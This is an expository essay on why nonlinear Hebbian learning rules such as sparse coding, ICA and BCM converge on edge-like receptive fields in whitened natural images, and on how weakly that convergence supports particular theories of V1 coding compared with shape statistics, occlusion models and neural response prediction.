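$$E = \tfrac12\,\|\mathbf{x}-y\,\mathbf{w}\|^2+\lambda S(y)$$

In the inference step $\mathbf{w}$ stays fixed, with length one, and $y$ settles where the derivative of $E$ is zero:

$$y+\lambda S'(y)=\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x}$$

Solving this for $y$ gives a response curve. If $S(y)$ is the absolute value of $y$, the response is $u-\lambda$ when $u$ exceeds $\lambda$ and zero otherwise. The sparsity penalty has turned into a firing threshold. In the learning step $y$ stays fixed and the weights move downhill on $E$:

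$$\Delta\mathbf{w}\propto(\mathbf{x}-y\,\mathbf{w})\,y = \mathbf{x}\,y-y^2\,\mathbf{w}$$

The second term only shortens $\mathbf{w}$, which the rescaling does anyway. The first term is ordinary Hebbian plasticity, so all the curvature in $f$ comes from the threshold.

In ICA, by contrast, the response is linear and the plasticity is nonlinear. Maximizing kurtosis gives $f(u)=u^3$. Bell and Sejnowski's infomax gives, up to scale, $f(u)=-\tanh u$. This rule weakens connections whose input agrees with the output, so it seems strange to call it Hebbian. But its integral, $-\log\cosh u$, is the infomax penalty with its sign reversed, so maximizing it reduces the average size of the response while the variance stays fixed.

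The third case is the BCM plasticity rule, which Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro proposed in 1982 to explain how neurons in V1 become selective, not as a theory of efficient codes. It uses $h(y)=y(y-\theta)$, where the threshold $\theta$ follows the average of $y^2$. Active connections strengthen when the response is above the threshold and weaken when it is below. If the neuron becomes too active, the threshold rises and the connections stop strengthening. Brito and Gerstner treat $\theta$ as constant on the time scale of learning, which puts BCM in the same form.

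| Rule | Response $g(u)$ | Plasticity $h(y)$ | Combined $f(u)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, absolute-value penalty | $u-\lambda$ above $\lambda$, otherwise 0 | $y$ | $u-\lambda$ above $\lambda$, otherwise 0 |
| ICA by kurtosis | $u$ | $y^3$ | $u^3$ |
| ICA by infomax | $u$ | $-\tanh y$ | $-\tanh u$ |
| BCM | S-shaped curve $\sigma(u)$ | $y(y-\theta)$ | $\sigma(u)\,(\sigma(u)-\theta)$ |
| Ordinary Hebbian learning | $u$ | $y$ | $u$ |

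For sparse coding with many units, the correspondence is looser. Each unit learns from the part of the patch that the other units have not yet represented. To get a rule that real neurons could follow, Brito and Gerstner replaced the fixed inhibition between units with learned inhibition, and dropped a term that makes a unit's weights depend on other units' weights. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for dropping the term, but in their simulations the filters did not change qualitatively without it.

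### Mixtures have lighter tails

It's still not obvious why functions as different as $u^3$ and $-\tanh u$ should lead to the same filters. The explanation starts with two properties of excess kurtosis that Hyvärinen and Oja use. For independent variables $s_1$ and $s_2$ and any number $\alpha$,

$$\operatorname{kurt}(s_1+s_2)=\operatorname{kurt}(s_1)+\operatorname{kurt}(s_2), \qquad \operatorname{kurt}(\alpha s_1)=\alpha^4\operatorname{kurt}(s_1)$$

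A source with a Laplace distribution and variance one has an excess kurtosis of 3. Now mix two such sources equally. To keep the variance at one, the mixture has to be $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$. The factor $1/\sqrt2$ to the fourth power is one quarter, so the kurtosis is $3/4+3/4=1.5$. An equal mixture of $n$ sources has

$$n\cdot\frac{3}{n^2}=\frac{3}{n}$$

With a hundred sources that is 0.03, and the mixture is practically Gaussian.

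Unequal mixtures fall in between. If the unit's response is $s_1\cos\theta+s_2\sin\theta$, its kurtosis is $3(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$, which is 3 at 0 degrees, about 1.9 at 30 degrees and 1.5 at 45 degrees. A rule that climbs kurtosis will therefore turn the weights towards whichever source is nearer, until the response contains only that source. (At exactly 45 degrees there is no slope, but any small disturbance tips it one way or the other.)

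Other functions can do this without computing kurtosis. For responses with variance one, the averages work out as follows:

| Response | Excess kurtosis | Average size of $u$ | Average of $\tfrac12(u-1)^2$ where $u>1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Laplace source | 3 | 0.71 | 0.061 |
| Equal mixture of two | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.051 |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0.80 | 0.038 |

Infomax reduces roughly the quantity in the middle column, and a unit with a firing threshold of 1 increases the quantity in the last. Both measures favour the single source over the mixture, as kurtosis does. The single source has more values near zero and more values far from zero than the mixture, and many different functions can detect that difference.

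In photographs, edges are analogous to the unmixed source. A small oriented filter responds strongly only when an edge is at the right position and angle. A filter that covers the whole patch sums many weakly related contributions, so the distribution of its responses is closer to Gaussian.

In *Receptive Field Formation in Natural Scene Environments*, Blais, Intrator and colleagues (1998) directly tested how much the filters depend on such rare events. They trained a single model neuron, deleted the patches that had given it the strongest responses, and trained it again. With the BCM and kurtosis rules, deleting less than half a percent of the patches noticeably changed the filter's orientation, phase or spatial frequency. The deleted patches were mostly high-contrast edges. A rule based on skewness, which measures asymmetry, depended less on extremes, and a noticeable change required deleting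 more than 5% of the patches.

Brito and Gerstner simulated a squint by giving a neuron two unrelated patches, one for each eye. The neuron developed a receptive field in only one eye, as experimenters have also observed. The arithmetic of mixtures explains this result too, because a filter that used both eyes equally would add two independent responses and so lose half its kurtosis.

### Ten functions and their opposites

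For their main simulations, Brito and Gerstner took a million patches of 16 by 16 pixels from Olshausen and Field's photographs and whitened them completely. They first compared five predefined filters without any training: a random pattern, a fine wave, a coarse wave, a centre-surround filter and a small Gabor function. The Gabor function had the highest average $F$ for all five functions $f$ that they took from existing models.

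They then trained single units from random starting weights with ten functions, four times each. Seven of the ten led to localized, oriented filters:

- the function from BCM and the spiking neuron, which is first zero, then negative, then positive,
- three response curves from sparse coding, each with a different penalty,
- the infomax function $-\tanh u$,
- the cubic function $u^3$,
- $-\sin u$.

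The last of these has no theory of vision behind it at all.

With the signs of these seven functions reversed, the units learned patterns that looked random. We would expect this from an earlier theorem. *Independent component analysis by general nonlinear Hebbian-like learning rules* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1998) proved that practically any nonlinear $f$ divides the possible source distributions into two groups. The rule finds sources from one group, and the same rule with a minus sign finds sources from the other. With a reversed function, the rule finds the responses with the lightest tails, which in the example above are even mixtures of many sources. It isn't surprising that the filters have no recognizable shape, because a great many different mixtures are almost equally Gaussian.

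One can predict which sign will work without any images. Brito and Gerstner define a selectivity index,

$$SI=\frac{\langle F(l)\rangle-\langle F(g)\rangle}{\sigma_F}$$

where $l$ is a Laplace variable, $g$ here is a Gaussian variable, both have variance one, and $\sigma_F$ is a positive scale factor. A positive index means that $F$ rewards heavy tails. For $f(u)=u^3$, $F$ is $u^4/4$, which averages 1.5 for the Laplace variable and 0.75 for the Gaussian, so the index is positive.

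A linear response above a threshold has a positive index only if the threshold is above zero. At a threshold of exactly zero, $F$ is half the squared response on the positive side, which averages $\tfrac14$ for both distributions. If the BCM-like function becomes negative at 1, it must become positive again before about 3.5 to have a positive index. An ordinary S-shaped function centred on zero has a negative index and so would not learn edges, but it would if its centre were moved more than about 1.2 to either side. Roughly half of all functions have an index of the right sign, so the choice of function is wide but not unlimited.

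The same five functions also gave consistent results for other kinds of input. When Brito and Gerstner used segments of recorded speech, the learned fields were limited in both time and frequency. When they used the outputs of simulated complex cells, a unit came to prefer one orientation across neighbouring positions. In both cases, the learned field had a heavier-tailed response distribution than the alternatives they tested.

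### What the simulations say about sparseness

All these filters came from units trained alone. Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper had emphasized overcomplete codes, which have more units than input dimensions. A single unit cannot form an overcomplete code, so overcompleteness is not necessary for an edge filter to form.

Whether sparseness is necessary depends on what the word means. It can mean that a unit's summed input has a heavy-tailed distribution. The successful functions select for that, so sparseness in this sense is part of the explanation. It can also mean that neurons fire seldom, or that only a few of them are active at a time. The theory that V1 describes each image with a few active neurons requires this second kind of sparseness, but Brito and Gerstner found that learning does not. The linear units of ICA respond at least a little to almost every patch, yet they learn edge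 filters.

They raise a related objection to the usual statistical reading of sparse coding, in which the penalty represents an assumption about how often and how strongly each feature occurs. Quite different penalties lead to nearly the same filters, and the actual responses generally do not match any of the assumed distributions, so such a match does not explain why the model learned edges. The penalty needs to favour heavy tails, but its exact form otherwise makes little difference.

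### Functions that cannot find edges

The remaining three of the ten functions failed with either sign. One was the straight line, $f(u)=u$. Its integral is $u^2/2$, so the rule maximizes the variance of the response, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. On whitened patches that variance is the squared length of $\mathbf{w}$, which the rescaling fixes at one, so every direction is equally good.

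The other two functions were symmetric: $-\cos u$, and one that is zero between $-2$ and 2 and rises equally on both sides. If $f(-u)=f(u)$, then $F(-u)=-F(u)$. If every patch were exactly as common as its photographic negative, the positive and negative values of $F$ would cancel, and its average would be zero for every filter. Real photographs are not perfectly symmetric between light and dark, so the units still learned filters, which were localized but had no orientation.

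These failures occurred with the same photographs, whitening and single unit as the successes, so edges in the input are evidently not enough to produce Gabor-like filters. The learning rule must also be able to distinguish a heavy-tailed response from a Gaussian one.

### When the input is not white

So far every direction has had the same variance. Suppose instead that one direction in the data is a Laplace source with variance one, and another is Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is 20% larger. With $f(u)=u^3$ and weights of length one, the rule changes the weights to increase the average of $u^4$. This average is 6 for the Laplace source and $3\times1.2^4$, or about 6.2, for the noise, so the noise scores higher even though it contains nothing of interest. If the noise's variance is more than twice that of the source, the source is not even a local peak, and the weights will drift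 away from it wherever they start.

Something similar happens with photographs. Brito and Gerstner repeated their simulations with the filter that Olshausen and Field used in 1996. This filter would whiten images whose amplitude falls off exactly as $1/f$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency, but in this set of photographs the exponent is closer to 1.2. After filtering, the amplitude still falls off as about $f^{-0.2}$, so the variance drops by more than half over an eightfold increase in frequency. A network with only a few units learned waves that covered most of the patch, much like principal components, while one with 1,000 units learned localized filters.

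Some rules avoid the problem. Blais and colleagues trained the same neuron on the same scenes with six rules and two kinds of preprocessing. One was full whitening, and the other was a centre-surround filter like that of the retina, which leaves some correlations in place. They tried kurtosis in two forms:

$$K_1=\frac{E[y^4]}{E[y^2]^2}-3, \qquad K_2=E[y^4]-3\,E[y^2]^2$$

$K_1$ and $K_2$ are equal when the response variance is one. Doubling the response leaves $K_1$ unchanged but multiplies $K_2$ by 16, which gives directions of high variance a large advantage under $K_2$. On the retina-like input, $K_2$ gave receptive fields resembling those from PCA. $K_1$ and BCM gave fields at many orientations with either kind of preprocessing.

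It may seem odd that BCM belongs with $K_1$, since nothing in it divides by the variance. A follow-up by de Brito and Gerstner (2024), in *Learning what matters*, explains it. Suppose that a unit, which responds only to positive input, has to maximize the average of $(y/\sigma_y)^3$, where $\sigma_y^2=\langle y^2\rangle$. Differentiating shows that the weights should move in the direction

$$\langle\mathbf{x}\,y^2\rangle-\frac{\langle y^3\rangle}{\langle y^2\rangle}\,\langle\mathbf{x}\,y\rangle$$

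The last factor is the ordinary Hebbian term that leads to PCA, but with a minus sign, so it cancels the pull of the high-variance directions. The BCM rule has the form $\mathbf{x}\,y^2-\theta\,\mathbf{x}\,y$, and its threshold settles at exactly the required ratio. This works only if the length of the weight vector is free to change. The 2016 simulations fixed the length at one and treated $\theta$ as a constant, which removed the mechanism that makes BCM robust.

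To test this, de Brito and Gerstner built a network of 64 spiking neurons that received patches of photographs with their correlations intact. With the full plasticity rule, each neuron learned a localized field even without inhibition from the others. When they replaced the weakening term with one proportional to the existing weights, every neuron learned a field covering the whole patch, and inhibition between neurons then only partly localized the fields. So single units fail to learn localized fields from unwhitened images under rules that fix the length of the weight vector, but not under all nonlinear Hebbian rules. The full rule still requires inputs with an average of zero.

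### Network size and preprocessing

Gabor-like filters can differ in length, width and frequency. To see whether these details reveal which rule produced a filter, Brito and Gerstner calculated the average $F$ for Gabor functions of many shapes. For all five $F$ functions from existing models, the best filter on whitened patches was about 3 to 4 pixels wide. Position mattered only near the border of the patch, and horizontal and vertical filters scored slightly higher than tilted ones.

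A unit trained alone generally ends up near the peak, so most of the single units learned horizontal or vertical filters at random positions. In a network, inhibition prevents the units from all ending up there. With 50 units, the filters spread over different positions and some were tilted. With 1,000, they covered every combination of position and orientation and varied more in shape, because most units learned filters that scored less well. The number of units therefore affects how much the shapes vary, whatever the learning rule.

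Changing the learning rule had some effect. A version of sparse coding that penalizes the number of active units gave shorter filters than the others, and on the incompletely whitened images the BCM-like function gave longer filters than a simple threshold did. But these differences were small compared with those from changing the number of units or the whitening. Imperfect whitening adds a preference for smooth, extended patterns, and a small network has no competition to push units away from them. A larger network can use some units for the smooth patterns and have others left for edges.

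Brito and Gerstner suspect that this accounts for the differences in filter shape that other researchers had reported between sparse coding and ICA. Consistent with this, Bell and Sejnowski found that much of the difference between their basis functions and Olshausen and Field's disappeared when they used the same preprocessed images. The same problem affects comparisons of learned filters with V1 recordings, where one model may fit better than another only because it has more units or whiter input.

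### Methods that the explanation does not cover

Nonlinear Hebbian learning accounts for sparse coding, ICA, BCM and related spiking models, but not for several other methods that learn edge filters.

The k-means update is not $\mathbf{x}$ times a function of a single unit's summed input, because whether a centroid moves towards a patch depends on where all the other centroids are. But the argument for why k-means finds edges is related, since it also relies on whitened data extending farther along the directions of sparse sources.

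Image classifiers fit this explanation less well, because their weight changes also depend on the labels. The requirements partly overlap, since the localized fields that Ingrosso and Goldt obtained required non-Gaussian inputs, and nonlinear Hebbian learning would also find no structure in whitened Gaussian data. But the networks that Lufkin and colleagues studied need pixels with negative excess kurtosis to develop localized fields. These fields also have no orientation, although Lufkin and colleagues mention that centre-surround filtering of the input divided them into subfields. A theory that explained everything by heavy-tailed responses to edges would not have predicted these results.

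Slow feature analysis depends on how its input changes over time, so the average of $F(\mathbf{w}^T\mathbf{x})$ over still images has no place in it.

PCA with a window is the clearest exception. It uses the linear function $f(u)=u$, which cannot find edges in whitened photographs, but it produces edge-like filters from blurred Gaussian noise, where no direction has heavier tails than any other. Brito and Gerstner acknowledge that the brain may have a similar window. They write that if the limited reach of a neuron's incoming connections keeps receptive fields in V1 small, then the localization has nothing to do with higher-order statistics.

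## How much edge filters support a coding theory, and which measurements do better

Bayes' rule shows how strongly the edge-shaped receptive fields in V1 support sparse coding over another theory. Let $E$ be the observation that simple cells have Gabor-like receptive fields, and let $S$ and $T$ be two theories of what V1 does. Then

$$\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(T\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid T)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(T)}$$

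The last fraction is the odds between the theories before anyone looked at the receptive fields. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the observation should move those odds. If the ratio is close to one, the observation is non-diagnostic, meaning that it doesn't help us choose between the two theories.

### The likelihood ratio with invented numbers

Nobody knows the real probabilities, so all the numbers in this calculation are invented. Suppose that sparse coding predicts edge filters with probability 0.95, and that a rival theory, on which V1 makes its outputs independent, predicts them with probability 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 1.06. Someone who began with even odds should now give sparse coding a probability of

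$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.90}\approx 0.51$$

The rival could instead be a linear theory, in which V1 computes the ordinary principal components of whole patches. Those components are waves, so we might assign a full set of edge filters a probability of 0.02 under this theory. The likelihood ratio is then about 48, which raises the probability of the coding theory from 50% to 98%. The receptive fields are therefore nearly decisive against the linear theory, even though they barely count against the previous rival.

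Most people don't want to compare sparse coding with one named rival, though. They want to know whether it is true, which means comparing it with all the alternatives at once. The probability of the filters if sparse coding is false is an average over those alternatives, weighted by how plausible each one is:

$$P(E\mid \text{not } S)=\sum_i P(T_i\mid \text{not } S)\,P(E\mid T_i)$$

In 1996 a reader might have thought that every alternative was like principal component analysis (PCA), which makes the average 0.02 and the ratio 48. Suppose the reader then learns of other methods that each produce edge filters with probability 0.90, and gives them half of the weight among the alternatives. The average rises to 0.46 and the ratio falls to about 2. If those methods get nine tenths of the weight, the ratio is 1.17, and a 50% probability that the theory is right rises only to 54%. Most of the support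 that looked strong in 1996 has disappeared, although nobody has found anything wrong with the experiment.

Recording more cells with edge-shaped receptive fields adds little support for a coding theory. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would give a combined ratio of about 1.8. Recordings from ten species would not be independent, because whatever makes one of them uninformative also applies to the others.

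Describing the filters more exactly can help distinguish between coding theories. PCA with a Gaussian window predicts fairly well that a single cell will look like an edge detector, but it does not predict a family of edge-like receptive fields covering many positions, orientations and sizes. Sparse coding predicts the family much better than PCA does, but the single cell only slightly better.

Experimenters who search the cortex with bars and gratings will mostly find cells that respond to bars and gratings, whatever V1 is doing. This raises the probability of finding edge filters under every coding theory.

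### What the agreement between methods does support

The agreement seems to be evidence for something broader than any single theory. Sparse coding, independent component analysis (ICA) and k-means all find edges in whitened photographs, so photographs probably contain edge-like structure that many procedures can detect, and V1 has probably adapted to it. But Sanger's network learned edge-like fields from blurred noise, so some of the resemblance may come from the limited reach of a neuron's connections.

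Brito and Gerstner draw a biological conclusion from the same agreement. If so many learning rules produce edge filters, then these filters are easier to learn than people had thought, and a model can be right about how the cortex learns even if it gets some details of neurons wrong. Different species or brain areas could have different kinds of plasticity and still develop similar receptive fields. This makes it more likely that the cortex uses some rule from the class, because the class is large and real synapses need not match any one formula, but it doesn't show which one. Brito and Gerstner accept this too, and write that studying how receptive fields develop is not enough to distinguish between models.

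Cao and Yamins (2021) offer a more ambitious reply in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, where they ask how many solutions a task has. They picture all possible settings of a network as a landscape in which height represents performance. If the landscape has many distant peaks, the solution we observe is mostly an accident of history, and we learn only that it was sufficient. If it has a single peak, any system that does the task well must have certain features, so finding them in both a brain and a model is no coincidence. They argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, which they call the contravariance principle.

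Their first example is Olshausen and Field's model. They think its two competing goals, accuracy and low activity, give a useful framework for testing explanations that appeal to evolutionary pressure on V1. But they see the model as a step towards networks that are trained on harder tasks, such as recognizing objects, and that must also account for later visual areas.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the principle into theorems. They call two networks weakly aligned at a layer if a linear map, plus a constant, converts one network's summed inputs into the other's. Strong alignment means the individual units match one to one, apart from scale. Weak alignment at two successive layers implies strong alignment at the first, provided the task makes real use of the nonlinearity between them.

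To see why, take a layer of two units with summed inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, where each unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layer's output has kinks where $z_1=0$ or $z_2=0$. Suppose the summed inputs in a second network are $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$. Before the nonlinearity, the two layers contain the same information, and a linear map converts one into the other. After it, the second network's kinks lie along the diagonals $z_1=\pm z_2$. No linear map can move a kink, so none can convert one network's outputs into the other's, and the next layers cannot match.

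If a layer has $d$ units, and no network of the same design can solve the task with fewer than $m$ nonlinear units in that layer, then at least a fraction $m/d$ of the units must match. For example, if the layer has 64 units and the task needs 48, at least three quarters must match. Another theorem covers minimal networks, which are roughly those without redundant units. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at the last layer, then they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers, apart from exceptional settings of the weights.

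Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, and they give Gabor-like filters as an example of what needs explaining. They leave to future work whether brains are minimal in this sense and whether learning tends to avoid the exceptional settings.

Edge filters fit this argument poorly. Chowers and Weiss's classifiers recognized the objects in CIFAR-10 about as well with a random first layer, so the task evidently doesn't require edge filters. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which require the networks' outputs to agree closely, because equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that. A hard task isn't needed to produce edge filters either, since k-means finds them, and so does a single unit whose learning rule is $-\sin u$. The methods share photographs and whitening much more obviously than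 they share a difficult goal. So even if contravariance holds for deeper layers, finding edge filters in both V1 and a classifier is weak evidence that the two do the same job.

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, object to a common inference, that the brain works as a model does because the model's performance resembles human behaviour or brain activity. As a University of Basel talk abstract (2021) summarizes the objection, this inference looks like a valid deduction but affirms the consequent. Applied to V1, the fallacy would be to argue that if the cortex uses a sparse code, simple cells will have edge-shaped fields, and that because they do, the cortex uses a sparse code.

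Inferring a coding theory from the edge filters it predicts is deductively invalid. But most scientific evidence has the same form, and a successful prediction can support a theory without proving it. The strength of that support depends on whether the prediction would have come true anyway. The objection is therefore strongest when the likelihood ratio is close to one, as it is for edge filters, and much weaker when a theory predicts something that its rivals don't.

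### Shape statistics from macaque cells

One place to look for such predictions is the detailed shapes of receptive fields. In *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, Ringach (2002) measured these shapes in anaesthetized macaques by showing rapid sequences of gratings and working out which ones had made each cell fire. Small eye movements can ruin these measurements, so Ringach discarded 37 of the 107, leaving 70 cells.

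Ringach fitted a Gabor function to each field and reduced its shape to two numbers,

$$n_x=\sigma_x f,\qquad n_y=\sigma_y f$$

where $f$ is the spatial frequency of the stripes, $\sigma_x$ is the width of the envelope across them and $\sigma_y$ its width along them. Both widths are thus in units of one cycle of the wave. A field with $\sigma_x=0.1$ degrees and $f=1.5$ cycles per degree has an $n_x$ of 0.15, and is close to a single blob. With $\sigma_x=0.2$ and $f=3$, $n_x$ is 0.6 and several stripes fit under the envelope. Moving, turning or enlarging a field leaves both numbers unchanged, which makes it possible to compare cells with filters measured in pixels.

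The macaque cells lay roughly along a curve, from blobs near the origin to long fields with several stripes. ICA's filters were bunched together because they were nearly copies of one shape at different positions, tilts and sizes, and they had more stripes than real cells. The receptive fields from sparse coding were more varied, but most of them also had too many stripes. Neither method produced many blobs, which are common in macaque V1.

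The phases of the macaque fields also clustered around the two symmetric cases, a bar with matching flanks and an edge with one light and one dark side. Sharply tuned cells tended to have edge-like fields, and sparse coding shows the same tendency towards edges. But in Loxley's version, which requires every basis function to be a Gabor function, learning the phases apparently brought no benefit. Two models with the same kind of sparsity penalty can therefore give different results for phase, which makes it hard to say what sparse coding as a theory predicts about it.

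Ringach thought it premature to reject either theory over the missing blobs, because the predicted shapes also depend on the choice of images, how the modeller preprocesses them, the algorithm, and whether the images move. Brito and Gerstner later confirmed that preprocessing and network size can change the shapes more than the learning rule does. Ringach also suggested that squared error may be the wrong measure of how well a code represents an image, or that the purpose of simple cells may not be to represent the whole image.

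### Five algorithms and 60,000 models

A wide search over settings might solve the problem if implementation details were the cause. Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011) ran such a search in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, using five algorithms: ICA, sparse coding, k-means, sparse autoencoders and restricted Boltzmann machines. They trained about 60,000 models in all and, for each algorithm, reported the settings that best fitted the recordings.

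The vision comparison used whitened patches from ten outdoor photographs and compared five properties of the learned fields with macaque data: length, aspect ratio, preferred spatial frequency, and sharpness of tuning for frequency and for orientation. All five algorithms roughly matched the macaque distributions, except for preferred frequency. They also produced less varied shapes than Ringach had measured, and none produced the low-frequency blobs.

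Saxe and colleagues then tested the algorithms on abnormal visual input. In an earlier experiment, kittens had worn goggles, starting in their third week, that let through little except one orientation, and many more cells than usual came to prefer that orientation. To imitate the goggles, Saxe and colleagues removed all but one orientation from some of the photographs, blurred the result slightly, and mixed these patches with normal ones. Every algorithm learned a disproportionate number of filters at the goggle orientation.

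Results for other senses followed the same pattern. With recordings of speech and natural sounds, all five algorithms reproduced several properties of cells in the auditory cortex, but none reproduced the cells' preference for sounds that fluctuate at intermediate rates. Adding a pulsed tone to the recordings produced a disproportionate number of units tuned to that tone, as happens in rats raised hearing one. The touch data came from 1,248 grasps of objects dusted with white powder, which marked the volunteers' latex gloves at the points of contact. The learned receptive fields generally stayed within one finger, as they do in monkeys. When the researchers fused two fingers of the glove, some fields spanned both, as in monkeys with surgically joined fingers.

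Saxe and colleagues report that the five algorithms gave qualitatively similar results in all of these settings. They attribute this to all five searching for a sparse representation that preserves information about the input. They took the results as support for an old proposal that all the primary sensory areas learn in a similar way.

The goggle result is therefore about equally likely under all of these algorithms, so it does little to distinguish them. It does count against theories in which experience doesn't influence the receptive fields. It probably wouldn't rule out even PCA, whose filters also rotate when the photographs are rotated. Touch separates PCA from the other algorithms better, because PCA's components typically spread over several fingers.

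A good fit is also weaker evidence for a theory when it comes from choosing the best of many settings. A theory that matches the data at one setting in a hundred has predicted less than one that matches at nearly all of them. To address this concern, Saxe and colleagues checked that settings chosen to fit one sense still worked fairly well for the other two. They also note that they could not assess whether the resulting codes were efficient, because they had fitted their models to recordings. The shared failures are harder to attribute to the choice of settings, since even an extensive search did not produce the blobs.

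### Blobs and occlusion

The five algorithms might lack blobs because of how they assume images are put together. Sparse coding and ICA assume that the parts of an image add up, but in a real scene a near object hides whatever is behind it. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) tested whether this matters by comparing two sparse coding models that differed only in the rule for combining parts.

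In both models, each basis function is either present in a patch or absent. At each pixel, the linear model adds the values of the basis functions that are present, while the occlusion model keeps only the value with the largest magnitude. If two basis functions have values of 0.8 and 0.5 at a pixel, the linear model gives 1.3 and the occlusion model gives 0.8. If the values are $-0.6$ and 0.5, the results are $-0.1$ and $-0.6$. The occlusion model only approximates occlusion, because it keeps the value with the largest magnitude whether or not that value belongs to the nearer object.

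Both models learned many Gabor-like fields from the same photographs. But a high percentage of the occlusion model's fields were blobs, which Bornschein and colleagues call globular fields, almost regardless of how many units the model had. The percentage was much lower in the linear model, and lower still in standard sparse coding, which uses continuous coefficients. Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice all show substantial percentages of globular fields, higher than in the linear models and somewhat lower than in the occlusion model.

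Bornschein and colleagues also explain why. Suppose two bright bars cross at right angles, each with a value of 1 along its length and 0 elsewhere. Their sum is 2 at the crossing and 1 along the arms. A linear model with continuous coefficients can halve these values to 1 and 0.5. The dark flanks of real Gabor functions weaken the arms further, so the result is close to a blob, and the model doesn't need separate units for blobs. If its units can only be on or off, a linear model can't scale the bars down, and the crossing comes out too bright. Under the occlusion rule, the value is 1 everywhere on both bars, so the result is a cross. A model that follows this rule has to learn blobs as separate parts, which it uses mostly for corners and the ends of lines.

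This is better evidence than the edge filters were, because the two models make different predictions and the recordings fall nearer to one of them. The models' predictions also differed under two kinds of preprocessing, and when both models had the same fixed level of sparsity. But Bornschein and colleagues cite two linear models that also learn many blobs when sparsity is set by hand to particular levels. In their own models the level came from the data, which they argue makes the comparison fairer. The measured percentages also depend on the stimuli. Earlier experimenters probably overlooked blob-like cells because they searched with bars and gratings, so for a long time the recordings agreed with the Gabor-only models better than they should have.

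Both models use a sparse code, so using the blobs to compare them tests how V1 combines the parts of an image, but not whether V1's code is sparse.

### How much coding efficiency orientation brings

Comparing filter shapes does not test the theories' explanation for why V1 has edge filters. If V1 has them because they make its code less redundant, they should reduce redundancy by a worthwhile amount. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge measured this reduction by comparing ICA's oriented filters with transformations that only remove correlations.

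One of their measures was the multi-information, which is the amount by which the separate entropies of the outputs exceed their joint entropy:

$$I(\mathbf{u})=\sum_i H(u_i)-H(\mathbf{u})$$

Multi-information is the sum of the outputs' individual entropies minus their joint entropy, and it is zero if the outputs are independent. PCA and ICA filters for whitened patches differ only by a rotation, which leaves the joint entropy unchanged. Any advantage of ICA must therefore come from lower individual entropies.

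A simple calculation suggests that the advantage of ICA over PCA may be modest. A Gaussian output with variance one has an entropy of 2.05 bits, and a heavy-tailed Laplace output with the same variance has 1.94 bits, about 0.1 bits less. Two neighbouring pixels with a correlation of 0.95 share about 1.7 bits if they are Gaussian, and any method that removes correlations removes all of this redundancy. Real ICA outputs have heavier tails than a Laplace variable, but PCA outputs are heavy-tailed too, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of the size of the advantage.

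Eichhorn and colleagues found that ICA had only a small advantage by all their criteria, which included how many bits a code needs to reach a given accuracy. They also fitted the patches with a spherically symmetric distribution, which has only two parameters and treats every direction in the whitened data alike. It described the patches better than ICA's model did, even though edge filters have no advantage over other filters under this model. All filters tend to respond strongly to the same high-contrast patches. A spherically symmetric distribution can capture this tendency, but ICA's model can't because it assumes that the filters' responses are independent.

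This is a serious problem for the claim that V1 has oriented cells in order to reduce redundancy, at least if its cells are linear filters. It is less of a problem for the claim that the cortex learns oriented filters through a rule like ICA's, because such a rule moves the weights towards the best filter it can find, even if that filter is only slightly better than the others. Distinguishing these two claims requires measuring the gain, since both are consistent with the same filters.

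### Predicting the responses of V1 neurons

Another test is to show an animal new photographs and see which model best predicts how its neurons respond. Santiago Cadena and colleagues (2019) ran this test on V1 neurons in awake monkeys. They compared standard models, built from linear filters or banks of Gabor-like wavelets, with two kinds of deep network. One used features from a network trained to recognize objects, and the other learned directly from the recorded responses. The deep networks predicted the responses about equally well, and both did better than the standard models.

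According to Cao and Yamins, an early layer of an object-recognition network predicts V1 responses substantially better than either Gabor filters or Olshausen and Field's sparse code. They conclude from such findings that V1 is best understood as an early stage of a system that has to solve high-level visual tasks, and that its cells only approximate Gabor filters or a sparse code.

The test separates models that edge filters could not. These models all contain Gabor-like filters, so their different scores must come from something else, such as what happens after the first filtering step. It is less clear that the scores support object recognition as the purpose of V1, because the network that learned directly from the recordings was not trained to recognize objects and did about as well. Yamins and Nayebi also note that even networks with random weights often predict neural responses well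 above chance, though usually not as well as trained ones. A fair test of the purpose would compare networks of the same design trained for different purposes, with an untrained network as a baseline.

The way researchers connect a model to the neurons can also hide differences. They usually predict each neuron's response $r$ as a weighted sum of the model's outputs $\mathbf{u}$, choosing the weights $\boldsymbol\beta$ to minimize

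$$\big\langle (r-\boldsymbol\beta^T\mathbf{u})^2\big\rangle+\kappa\,\|\boldsymbol\beta\|^2$$

where the second term, with strength $\kappa$, discourages large weights. Suppose that a second model's outputs are a rotation of the first's, $\mathbf{u}'=Q\mathbf{u}$. The weights $Q\boldsymbol\beta$ then give exactly the same predictions and have the same length, so the two models get exactly the same score. The PCA, ICA and ZCA filters that Bell and Sejnowski compared are related in this way. This test therefore can't distinguish edge filters from waves or from single blurred pixels, unless the models apply some nonlinearity before the weighted sum.

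Stricter comparisons match single units with single neurons. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the choice of comparison matters little for networks that solve hard tasks, because their theorems imply that a good linear match is also a match between units. But the choice does matter in current practice. They cite work by Ansh Soni and colleagues in which, across a range of models, scores from linear prediction correlated at only 0.73 with scores from a method that compares which images evoke similar responses.

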